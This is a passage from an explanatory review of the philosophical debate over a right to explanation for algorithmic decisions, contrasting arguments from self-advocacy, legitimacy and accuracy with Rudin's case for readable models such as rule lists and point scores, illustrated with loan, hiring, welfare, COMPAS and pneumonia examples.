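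The view also applies to decisions made without software. In Vredenburgh's other main example, Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge.

### Rules, reasons and causes

All three abilities require knowing the rule, but they differ in what else they require. To argue about a rule, or about how someone applied it, people also need to know the main reasons for it. Vredenburgh calls an explanation that gives these reasons a rule-based normative explanation. The lender in the loan example would have to say that it deducts a point for each home move and give its reason, perhaps that borrowers who move are harder to trace. An applicant who moved two streets away to save on rent could then reply that the reason doesn't apply to them.

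To plan, people need a rule-based causal explanation, which combines the rule with general facts about what causes the result the rule is meant to select for. A counterfactual explanation would show the applicant only that the lender would have approved the loan if they hadn't moved. Vredenburgh wants the applicant to learn what helps people repay loans. People who act on that knowledge become better borrowers, whereas acting on the counterfactual may only improve their rating under the lender's formula. She concedes that finding such causes takes social science, and a lender's repayment records mostly show correlations.

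It is hard to show that an explanation is necessary, because people might need only evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, was able to file a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission without an explanation from any employer.

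Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. They need to be told the employer's reason before they can see what is wrong with it.

Explanations must also be affordable to provide. They are useful only if both true and intelligible, but a simple account of a complex system may omit what matters, and most people can't use a full one. Tailoring explanations to each person would help but would be very expensive for decision-makers. Vredenburgh instead proposes a general description of the rules, along with experts who help people use it for free. Caseworkers used to give this kind of help in Indiana's welfare system. When the state automated its eligibility decisions,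 people received notices reading "failure to cooperate". A state senator complained that recipients no longer had anyone to call to find out which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many such notices can also spot patterns that no single claimant could.

The free experts make the costs easier to bear, but they also weaken the argument that an explanation is necessary. If everyone in Behm's position had a free advocate, the evidence he had might be enough for them too. The argument then supports only the narrower claim that somebody on the applicant's side needs to know the rule and the reasons for it.

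People can also do only so much with general rules. Vredenburgh thinks they can often correct a mistake without a detailed account of their own case, and this is true of the lender's points formula. If the lender wrongly counts a missed payment against an applicant, the applicant can redo the sum and see that the score is too low. With the thousand-tree model, the lender might truthfully say that missed payments weigh heavily, but the applicant can't calculate a score from that. To find the error, they would have to see the data the lender used about them.

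Some systems may be too complex to summarize accurately. What Vredenburgh would require of them depends on what is at stake. If the stakes are high and the system imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, the right to an explanation rules out an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to understand how to comply. Dismissing a teacher looks like such a case. If the system distributes benefits people compete for, more abstract explanations are acceptable, provided they leave the competitors on a roughly equal footing. Vredenburgh uses this distinction to make sense of American law, which treats credit as something like an entitlement and requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal. Employers, by contrast, generally have to justify a hiring practice only once there is evidence of discrimination.

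### Other grounds for the duty

Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* begins with those who hold power rather than the people they decide about. By power he means one-way control, such as a lender's ability to shape the prospects of an applicant who can't do the same in return. Lazar argues that good results aren't normally enough to justify power. Those who hold it must also exercise it by proper procedures, which makes it legitimate, and they must have the right to hold it. He calls this right authority and says it comes from authorisation by the community.

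Lazar argues that authority can't be given in secret. Suppose a town has a computer pick 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The constable really was chosen but can't prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

On this view, decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community. They need not explain every decision if they could do so when asked. An explanation of the whole system may be enough if a reasonably competent citizen can follow it. If publishing the details would let people game the system, decision-makers can explain it in confidence to the public's representatives.

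Lazar accepts that a patient may sensibly prefer an unexplained treatment to an explained one that works less well. But trials can show that the treatment works, and a doctor usually wants what the patient wants. Many decisions about people can't be tested this way, and the interests of a lender or a welfare agency may conflict with those of the person it assesses. The argument is weaker for private companies than for public agencies, because a company such as a bank mostly acts with the public's permission rather than in its name. Lazar says such a company must still be able to show its authorisation but may not have to meet the full procedural standards.

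Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base businesses' duty to explain on consent. Customers usually agree to the use of their data before anyone can say what a learning system will do with it. Kim and Routledge therefore understand informed consent as an assurance of trust in an incomplete transaction, and argue that it already includes a right to an explanation afterwards. Lazar has less faith in consent, pointing out that it means little if the only alternative is to stay out of digital life, and that one person's data can reveal things about others who never agreed.

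In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) appeals to the value of knowing causes. Even when an algorithm is reliable, people may be unable to tell what made the difference to a decision. If the decision is life-changing, this can stop them from shaping their lives according to their own goals. The concern resembles the planning part of Vredenburgh's argument but doesn't depend on a theory of fair institutions.

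Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration of their case. Part of this duty concerns evidence, and a decision-maker can breach it by, for instance, ignoring available evidence or using evidence that is morally inadmissible. The other part is practical and concerns how the decision-maker gets from the evidence to a decision. Decisions made with automated systems sometimes violate these duties, which Behrends and colleagues consider a weighty reason against using opaque systems.

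### The same loan with different facts

In the original loan example, the lender could satisfy several of these arguments with one good letter, but when the facts change, the arguments require different things of the lender.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the home move made the difference but won't say why moves count. That may satisfy Vaassen's concern, because the applicant now knows what to do differently, but it doesn't satisfy Vredenburgh's, because the applicant still can't tell whether the rule is sensible.

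Now suppose the applicant missed the payment while in hospital, and the lender has a letter on file confirming this, but its formula cannot take such letters into account. The lender can still describe its rule, its reasons and the nearest counterfactual accurately. If the lender owed it to the applicant to consider the letter, then on the view of Behrends and colleagues it has still wronged the applicant, and a fuller explanation would only describe that wrong. The applicant needs to know what evidence the lender had and which parts of it affected the decision.

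A state-owned bank might have two models that predict repayment equally well. One gives an applicant a score of 4, the other gives a 6, and an engineer picked the first for no particular reason. Knowing this wouldn't help the applicant much in planning another application, and no explanation of the first model would reveal it. But Lazar says an explanation should include arbitrary choices between models, because they show how easily the decision could have gone the other way. A regulator could receive this information even if the applicant didn't.

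Finally, suppose the lender approves the loan but has used records of the applicant's grocery shopping that a supermarket collected for its loyalty card. The applicant has no refusal to contest and no need to reapply. Under Kim and Routledge's argument, they would still seem entitled to learn how those records came to be used in a credit decision, because the claim comes from the trust they placed in whoever took the data.

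### When the criteria have to be discovered

Vredenburgh assumes that decision-makers have rules they can report, or could adopt some without making worse decisions. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) challenge this for open-ended decisions, in which decision-makers have to discover the criteria for a good choice instead of setting them in advance. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone can check it independently). In open-ended decisions, both requirements conflict with accuracy.

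Imagine a small company that wants someone to run customer support. Its hiring panel agrees to score candidates on experience, a written test and references. Ana comes first with 27 points out of 30. Ben gets 22, but asks in the interview why so many customers write in about the same invoice. The panel realises that most customer complaints have a single cause, which nobody had looked for. It now cares most about whether a candidate would find such causes, so it hires Ben. Assume that he is the better choice.

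Ana asks why she didn't get the job. If the company sends her the score sheet, she can check it, but it doesn't explain the result, because she came first on it. The company could truthfully say that Ben seemed more likely to find the causes of problems, but she couldn't check that, because the panel didn't have this criterion when it met her and nobody recorded how she did on it. Next time, the company could commit to hiring whoever scores highest. Its explanation would then be both true and checkable, but it would hire a worse employee.

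Cordasco and Véliz hold that AI systems face a trade-off with the same structure. A model trained on the records of past employees might find useful combinations of traits that nobody had thought to list. An employer could restrict the model to listed criteria so that candidates could check its reasons, but its predictions might get worse. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) suggests using opaque systems only to support people who make the decision and can explain it, instead of leaving people to check the system's outputs. That wouldn't remove the conflict, which also arose when the panel rejected Ana without using any software.

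Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to detailed, or "thick", explanations, because a duty to give them would systematically make decisions worse. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025) also criticises the idea of a general right, according to a summary by the research group MINT.

Cordasco and Véliz still think decision-makers sometimes owe thick explanations, on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. In the hiring case, legality could require the company to account for its choice if Ana had evidence that it rejected her because of a disability. Fairness might require the company to show that she had the same opportunity as Ben to discuss its problems. Trust would matter if Ana already worked there and her manager had promised the job to whoever came first on the score sheet. Each of these duties depends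 on some further fact about the case, whereas every candidate has an interest in self-advocacy.

The conflict is less severe after a decision than before it. Once the panel knows what it is looking for, it can write down the new criterion, call Ana back and assess both candidates on it. This takes another day but needn't make the choice any worse, and it gives her a reason she can check. But the company couldn't have told candidates beforehand what to prepare for. Open-ended criteria therefore make it harder for people to plan than to correct mistakes.

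Vredenburgh also defends a narrower right than the one Cordasco and Véliz reject. It covers general rules and the reasons for them, but usually not the motives behind a particular choice. In an interview with Stanford, she suggested that society seems to have decided that hiring needs fewer explanations than law does. But if the only general rule in an open-ended search is to hire the best person for the team, a right to know that rule is worth very little. For jobs like the one Ana wanted, Cordasco and Véliz's objection largely succeeds.

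### Benefits, fraud checks and credit

The objection is much weaker for most decisions about benefits, because legislators have already fixed the criteria. If a benefit is for people who earn less than a certain amount in a fortnight, a decision is accurate if it applies that rule to the right figures. The agency can explain the decision by giving the claimant the rule and the figures to check, and this doesn't make the decision any less accurate.

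In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an explanation of how the system worked exposed its errors. The automated system looked for people who had received too much in benefits, and estimated their fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly. Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income was A$26,000, so the system assigned them A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they had earned nothing. It could then demand repayment of benefits they had been entitled to. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own case. For Lazar, the explanation also revealed a failure of legitimacy, because the system was applying a rule it should not have been applying.

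The same agency may also make open-ended decisions, such as which files to check for fraud. It has to discover which patterns suggest fraud, and a pattern may stop being useful once claimants know about it. The agency therefore has a reasonable case for not telling people why it selected their file. It has no such case if it then cuts someone's payments, because it has to show that the person fails to meet the legal criteria.

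Credit falls between these cases. The lender decides in advance what counts as a bad loan but learns from data which facts about applicants predict one. It can tell applicants exactly what it has learned if it uses the points formula, but only roughly if it uses a thousand trees. Cordasco and Véliz's argument supports using the trees only if they predict repayment better than the formula does, which the lender can test on its own records.

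## The view that tested results matter more than explanation

Suppose the lender runs that test, and the thousand trees predict repayment better than the points formula. Several philosophers think the lender may then use the trees even if nobody can explain their outputs. In their view, what matters is how often a system is right, which people can find out by testing it. The argument is easiest to see in medicine, where patients can die if a model is less accurate.

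### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors used aspirin to relieve pain before anyone knew how it worked. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review of research on doctors and AI, reports the argument that opaque AI systems are therefore not radically different from the rest of medicine.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, examines what people want when they ask for a medical system's recommendations to be justified. For expert systems, older programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, a justification had to show why a recommendation was reasonable given the principles of the field. This requires a causal model of the disease and the treatment. Medicine often lacks such a model, and in those cases doctors can't meet the demand either.

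Insisting on explanations can also harm patients. Suppose 100 people at a screening clinic have cancer. An opaque model finds 92 of them and an explainable model finds 85, with the same number of false alarms. A clinic that chooses the explainable model misses seven more cancers. London, quoted in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), concludes that putting explainability before accuracy is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". This conclusion is limited to such domains, and it matters only if the opaque model is more accurate, which advocates of readable models often deny.

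### What a track record justifies

In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma based the view on a theory of knowledge called reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A doctor can trust the chemotherapy dose a system recommends if the system is reliable, just as people can trust a thermometer without knowing any physics. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that on this view, called computational reliabilism, nobody has to understand a system's inner workings to establish that it is reliable.

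Durán counts formal checks, expert competence and the way people build, use and maintain a system as evidence of its reliability, along with test scores. Buijsman's example is software that rates how criminal people are from photographs of their faces. It might score well on a test but would still be unreliable in this sense, because experts don't regard facial structure as a sign of criminality. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) ties reliability to the kinds of cases a system is used for, and adds that reliability gives people only defeasible reasons to act on an output, which other evidence can defeat. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient is unlike the people in a system's tests can disregard the dose it recommends.

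Testing works in the same way however complicated the model is. Suppose the lender runs the trees on 10,000 past loans that it didn't use to build them, and they are wrong about 8%. The standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0027$$

so the true error rate for similar loans is probably between 7.5% and 8.5%. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the trees work. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, stress that such evidence concerns a model's overall record and not any individual decision. They also describe how it can mislead. The population may change after the test, or the model may exploit an accidental pattern in the data. Some researchers use explanations to look for these flaws, while others think that cleaning the data or detecting unfamiliar cases is more efficient.

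A lender also learns only whether the people it approved repaid. To learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, it would have to lend to some of them anyway. A hospital, by contrast, can follow up patients whom a model classified as healthy and count the cancers it missed. A track record is therefore better evidence about a diagnostic model than about a credit model, and it is weakest for refused applicants, who have the most reason to complain.

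### Discrimination, disagreement and human opacity

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the usual reasons for requiring explanations don't hold up. As Buijsman summarises her argument, a system's reliability gives decision-makers the justification they need for relying on it, and the distribution of its outcomes can reveal discrimination. An auditor who finds that the lender refuses women more often than men with similar finances has found a problem without looking inside the model, and developers can reduce the gap without an explainable model. But these figures describe groups, so a woman who was refused can't learn from them whether her sex made the difference in her case.

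Krishnan also considers what people should do when their own judgement conflicts with the system's output, and suggests that they need to know only which features the system used. Sometimes that is enough. A loan officer who knows that the trees use only income, missed payments and home moves can tell that they did not use the hospital's letter about the missed payment. But if the officer considered the same facts and still disagrees with the output, a list of those facts won't show which is right.

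John Zerilli and colleagues compare software with the people it would replace. A human credit checker may form an opinion of an applicant in seconds, partly from their clothes. People are often wrong about their own motives, and a judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it. The reasons people give are useful summaries, but they don't reveal the mental processes behind a decision. Zerilli and colleagues therefore see a double standard in demands like the one a House of Lords committee made in 2018, that AI with a substantial effect on someone's life must be able to give a "full and satisfactory explanation". They support some form of right to explanation, but think it should require the short, practical kind of reason people give one another.

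Others, including Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose position Taylor mentions, want a higher standard for machines. One reason could be that a flaw in a bank's only model affects every applicant, while loan officers' prejudices vary. But software is easier to test. An auditor can resubmit an application with only the applicant's sex changed and see whether the score differs, which wouldn't work with a loan officer who remembers the first application.

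### Whether software has reasons to give

The arguments so far are reasons to doubt that explanations are necessary. Taylor also doubts that automated systems can give the explanations that the moral case requires.

Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that a short loan history made the difference. That may be enough for planning, because the applicant can build a longer history. To judge whether the refusal was fair, they also need to know why loan history counts. It might be good evidence of responsible borrowing, or it might only be a sign of wealth, in which case the rule could entrench inequality. Taylor says the applicant needs a reason explanation for that judgment, which gives the motive or justification behind a choice.

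Taylor argues that with complex models, it may be impossible to find out reliably what made the difference to a decision. The exact counterfactual search described earlier reduces this problem for tree-based models. Taylor sees a deeper problem in that an automated system has no reasons of its own, so asking for them is like asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

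The bank chooses what to keep secret, though, and the law can limit that choice, as the CJEU did when it rejected Austria's general exception for business secrets. But the law can't make the bank disclose a reason it never had. If the trees learned from past loans that people who apply late at night default more often, the bank may have no reason for using this pattern except that it predicts default. The bank can still tell the applicant that, and the applicant can object that it is a bad reason to refuse someone a home.

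Taylor's remaining objection is that a right to explanation would be radical, because it would subject banks, hospitals, schools and police forces to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries faced. Taylor doesn't think this objection is decisive, but thinks it means the argument in favour has to be stronger. American lenders already have part of this obligation, but they don't have to say why a factor counted, which Taylor thinks people often need to know to judge whether a decision was fair.

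Taylor recommends judging automated systems by what they do. This approach follows the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which looks at what women face rather than what men feel. In 2020, automated grades replaced final exams for many UK students, and students from underperforming schools received lower grades because the calculation took their schools' expected performance into account. Under Taylor's approach, an unjust pattern of results like this warrants a political response even without proof of anyone's intentions.

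Relying on tested results works best for harms that appear in the statistics. Taylor admits it is unclear how well information about outcomes serves the other purposes of explanation, such as autonomy. For example, a mortgage applicant who learns that the bank's model is right 92% of the time still doesn't know what to change.

### Three versions of the right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, examine a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of an entire automated system. They conclude that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what its defenders want. These verdicts can be matched with the different versions of the right in more than one way, and the following is one reconstruction.

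A right to have a specific decision explained may do little for a claimant who has lost a benefit. If the agency must already show people the income limit and the income it has on file for them, the claimant can check the recorded income against their payslips, and a right to an explanation adds little. If an opaque model made the decision, there may be no accurate explanation to give. In both cases, a right to have a person decide the claim again might correct more mistakes, because it would also help claimants who couldn't make use of an explanation. A defender of the right to an explanation can answer that the rule and the figures are the explanation. Vredenburgh's version, for example, is mostly a right to be told the general rules and the reasons behind them.

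Public reason is the idea that citizens should be able to justify their rules and institutions to one another by shared principles, without relying on claims that some could reasonably reject. An agency could try to meet this standard by showing that its system has a lawful purpose, makes fewer mistakes than its staff did and treats different groups fairly. Governments defend vaccination programmes in much the same way, without expecting everyone to understand the immunology. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar areas of social and natural science policy, and that this difference is unwarranted. One possible answer is that a benefits decision, unlike a vaccination programme, judges a particular person's record.

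Anyone explaining an entire system faces Vredenburgh's dilemma again, since few people can use a full account and a simple one may omit what matters. A regulator with the power to test the system might protect people better than either account. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk defends a system-level justification that avoids much of this dilemma, because officials can discuss in plain language how a system distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for that. A regulator's tests could show that an agency investigates poor districts more often, but they wouldn't settle whether it should.

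Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one. It is hard to know how rare these cases are, since by definition they go undiscovered without an explanation. Their rarity also may not matter much. Wrongful convictions are a small share of all convictions, and people still think everyone who is convicted should be able to appeal.

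### Accuracy and the people who use the tool

Buijsman reads London, Durán and Jongsma, and Krishnan as assuming that a procedure is just if it leads to the right results often enough. The philosopher John Rawls used criminal trials to illustrate imperfect procedures of this kind. Buijsman asks whether a hospital or a welfare agency should use an opaque system when the stakes are high, and leaves aside whether a doctor is justified in believing its output. Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results have reason to want explanations.

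A tool's accuracy isn't the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Suppose a loan officer and a tool each judge the same 100 applications:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 62 | 24 |
| Tool wrong | 8 | 6 |

The officer alone gets 70 right and the tool alone gets 86. They disagree in 32 cases. An officer who defers to the tool in a quarter of those, without knowing when it is right, gains six correct decisions and loses two, for a total of 74, which gives up most of the tool's advantage. An officer who could always tell which of them was right would reach 94, better than the tool alone. Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored good advice or stopped thinking for themselves, and argues that a good explanation would make it easier to tell when the tool is right.

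Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals have done little to improve decisions in most experiments, and argues that this is because they don't give people real understanding of the system. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, more optimistically, that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. If Buijsman is right about current methods, this part of the argument mainly supports explanations that most decision-makers don't yet have.

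Another reliabilist answer is to test the people and the tool together. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) develops a reliabilist account that distinguishes "ensemble-reliability" from "use-reliability", so its idea of reliability already extends beyond the algorithm alone. The lender could deal with the reliance problem without explaining anything by measuring how well its officers decide with and without the tool, and keeping the tool only if it helps.

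Buijsman also argues that explanations are needed to correct mistakes over time. A person may accept all the facts in their file but think the decision-maker drew the wrong conclusion from them. To contest that conclusion, they need to know the reasoning behind it. Developers also need to know why a system failed so they can prevent it from failing again. Sometimes they can guess the cause. Tesla's driving software, for example, mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The moon's shape and colour make the cause of that mistake fairly obvious, but many mistakes are subtler.

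Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed letting people challenge a system by suggesting a different boundary between approval and refusal, which is then tested against the existing one. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's boundary is, and that an alternative isn't justified just because it favours the complainant. A lender could at least compare the two boundaries on past loans and keep the one with fewer errors, though this wouldn't reveal what had gone wrong. Buijsman also grants that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to change a model's behaviour except retrain it on different data.

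### Explaining the decision and not the tool

Buijsman also accepts the arguments from self-advocacy, autonomy and legitimacy, but thinks they are compatible with using opaque tools, as long as people make the final decision and can explain it.

One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors then use the test results to explain their diagnosis. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. This arrangement saved work and found more cancers. A health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues automatically pays claims with a high enough score and sends the rest to employees, who judge them without help from AI. Every customer whose claim is rejected can therefore get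 reasons from the employee who rejected it.

The lender could copy the insurer by approving high-scoring applicants automatically and sending everyone else's file to a loan officer without the score. The officer could then explain each refusal without mentioning the trees.

But the trees would still determine who has to face an officer. If they send most single parents to an officer and approve most couples at once, a single parent who is refused could get an honest explanation that leaves out this difference in treatment. The arrangement also depends on approvals harming nobody, which is roughly true of insurance claims but false of jobs. If software automatically fills 15 of 20 interview places, the remaining candidates compete for five, and no human can tell them why the other 15 were chosen.

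### When the software does better alone

The hardest case for Buijsman is a fully automated system that makes fewer mistakes than people do. No officer can misuse its advice, so the argument about reliance doesn't apply, and adding a human reviewer may make the results worse. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results, all things considered, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain.

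The argument about correction also affects how to count those results. Suppose a welfare agency's staff wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 eligible claimants, and its software wrongly refuses 20. The staff give reasons, which help 35 of their 50 to win an appeal, leaving 15 without the benefit. The software gives no reasons, and only two of its 20 win, leaving 18. The staff leave slightly fewer people without the benefit, although they made more than twice as many mistakes. The agency could instead keep the software and let any refused claimant have a caseworker decide the claim again. If this corrected half of the software's errors, only 10 would remain, without anyone having explained the software. The caseworker could give reasons for the new decision, much as the insurer's employees do. But the caseworker may also approve people the software was right to refuse, so the agency would have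 to count those mistakes too.

If the automated system still performs better after such a count, Buijsman can rely only on the procedural arguments, and doesn't say how much accuracy they justify giving up. In cancer screening the answer is probably very little, for the reasons Lazar gave about medical treatment. A lender that claims its software outperforms its staff has a weaker case, because it can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans. An overall error rate also can't show that a particular claimant fails the legal test for a benefit.

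## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can read

The case for opaque systems depends on their being more accurate than models people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks they usually aren't, at least for the tables of facts that lenders and courts rely on. She therefore wants organisations to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

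### Why explanations of opaque models go wrong

Suppose the lender fits a short formula to the decisions of its thousand trees and offers the formula as an explanation. If the formula always matched the trees, the lender could use it instead of them. But a formula that matches the trees on only 90% of applicants misdescribes the trees' decisions on the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

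Even a formula that matches almost every output may use different inputs from the model it explains. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. With a linear formula, an effect of age could therefore look like an effect of race. Rudin claims only that ProPublica's formula couldn't show whether COMPAS depends on race.

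This argument works best against explanations that try to reproduce a model. A counterfactual can be exactly true without doing so, as when an exact search finds that €5,000 more income would have changed the decision. Rudin objects that counterfactuals leave out too much, especially when someone has to combine a score with facts that aren't in the model. For the applicant who missed a payment while in hospital, a loan officer using the points formula can see that the missed payment took 3 points off the score, add them back to the 4 and approve the loan at 7. If the officer is using the trees instead, a counterfactual about income doesn't show how much the hospital letter should count.

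Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. If they get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in a person's file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

### Rule lists, point scores and curves

Readable models come in several forms. The shortest is a rule list, a series of if-then statements that a person checks in order. Rudin gives one for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

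1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. The program looks for the model f that minimises

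$$\frac{\text{number of past cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{number of past cases}} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where the size is the number of rules and λ is the price of each one. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list with three rules and a 34% error rate totals 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list with ten rules and a 32% error rate totals 0.42, so the shorter list wins. An extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

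There are far too many possible lists to check each one, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them. For example, once it has found a list that totals 0.37, it can ignore every list with 37 or more rules, because the penalty alone would be at least that high. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A point score, like the lender's formula, adds up small whole numbers. RiskSLIM, a program for fitting such scores, restricts each weight to a whole number from −10 to 10 and penalizes every nonzero weight. One of its models for predicting rearrest within three years has five items. For instance, being 18 to 24 on release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%. Rudin says that fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights tends to give less accurate scores.

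Additive models replace each weight with a curve:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{missed payments}) + f_3(\text{home moves})$$

The lender's formula subtracts 3 points for every missed payment. An additive model might learn to subtract 3 points for the first, 1 for the second and hardly any for further ones. Anyone can look at the curve of these deductions and ask whether it makes sense. Explainable Boosting Machines, a leading type of additive model described in *Compositional Function Networks* (2025), build these curves with the boosting technique that many tree models use.

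A purely additive model can't represent every pattern. In the earlier tree example, moving home lowered the score only for people who had also missed a payment. Three separate curves can't express that, so developers may add a term that depends on two inputs together, which people can inspect as a small table.

### What readable models showed about COMPAS and pneumonia

Rudin reports that the three-rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error on the Florida data. The list is free and uses only age, sex and prior offences. The comparison shows that the courts gained little accuracy from the other factors COMPAS uses, but not that the list is accurate enough to justify keeping anyone in jail. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison also doesn't test a simple model against modern machine learning. According to Rudin, COMPAS's documentation suggests people could read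 the model if the company published it.

People who can read a model can spot a dangerous rule in it. In the 1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that having asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which made them less likely to die than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send patients with asthma home, they would have lost the care that was protecting them.

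The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, and others that nobody could see. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to pneumonia data and found the asthma effect again, this time as a separate term that doctors could inspect and remove. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, since those with asthma would have received intensive care too. This is a serious problem for the view that a good track record is enough.

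### Why a readable model is likely to exist

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set is the set of models, within some large class, whose error is at most a chosen margin θ above the lowest error in that class:

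$$\{\,f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \theta\,\}$$

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in loan data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO released the data for a competition in which entrants were supposed to build an opaque model and then explain it. The table lists five of the tested models, with the share of cases each got right and its AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so guessing scores 0.5.

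| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees) | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so most of these differences mean little. Despite their similar accuracy, the boosted trees relied most on an external risk estimate, while logistic regression relied most on the share of available credit people were using. A single tree with seven endpoints was also right about 72% of the time, and a computer found it in 8.1 seconds.

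Chance helps explain this. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers look identical in the lender's records, and 800 of them repaid. No model, however complex, can be right about more than 800 of them. Now suppose the lender also records many minor details, and the trees use them to split these borrowers into groups of 20. The groups will average four defaults each, but by chance some will have two and others seven. A model that treats these differences as real will do worse on new borrowers.

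According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), developers who notice this problem switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of models perform close to the best. Rudin and colleagues add a geometric argument. Suppose every complex model has a simpler one nearby that gives almost the same outputs. If the good complex models fill a large enough region, some of those simpler models must also lie inside it, and so must be good.

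The argument makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one. If a complicated rule determines the outcomes exactly, there may be no simple model that predicts them well. The trees' scores are outcomes of this kind. A short formula may therefore copy the trees poorly and still predict repayment as well as they do, which is why both parts of Rudin's case can be true.

Finding a readable model can also be hard, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) acknowledges. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests trying several very different methods on the data as a rough test. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model is worth looking for in it. Models that perform equally well may still reject different people, which some authors treat as a reason to reverse a decision.

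### How large the gap is now

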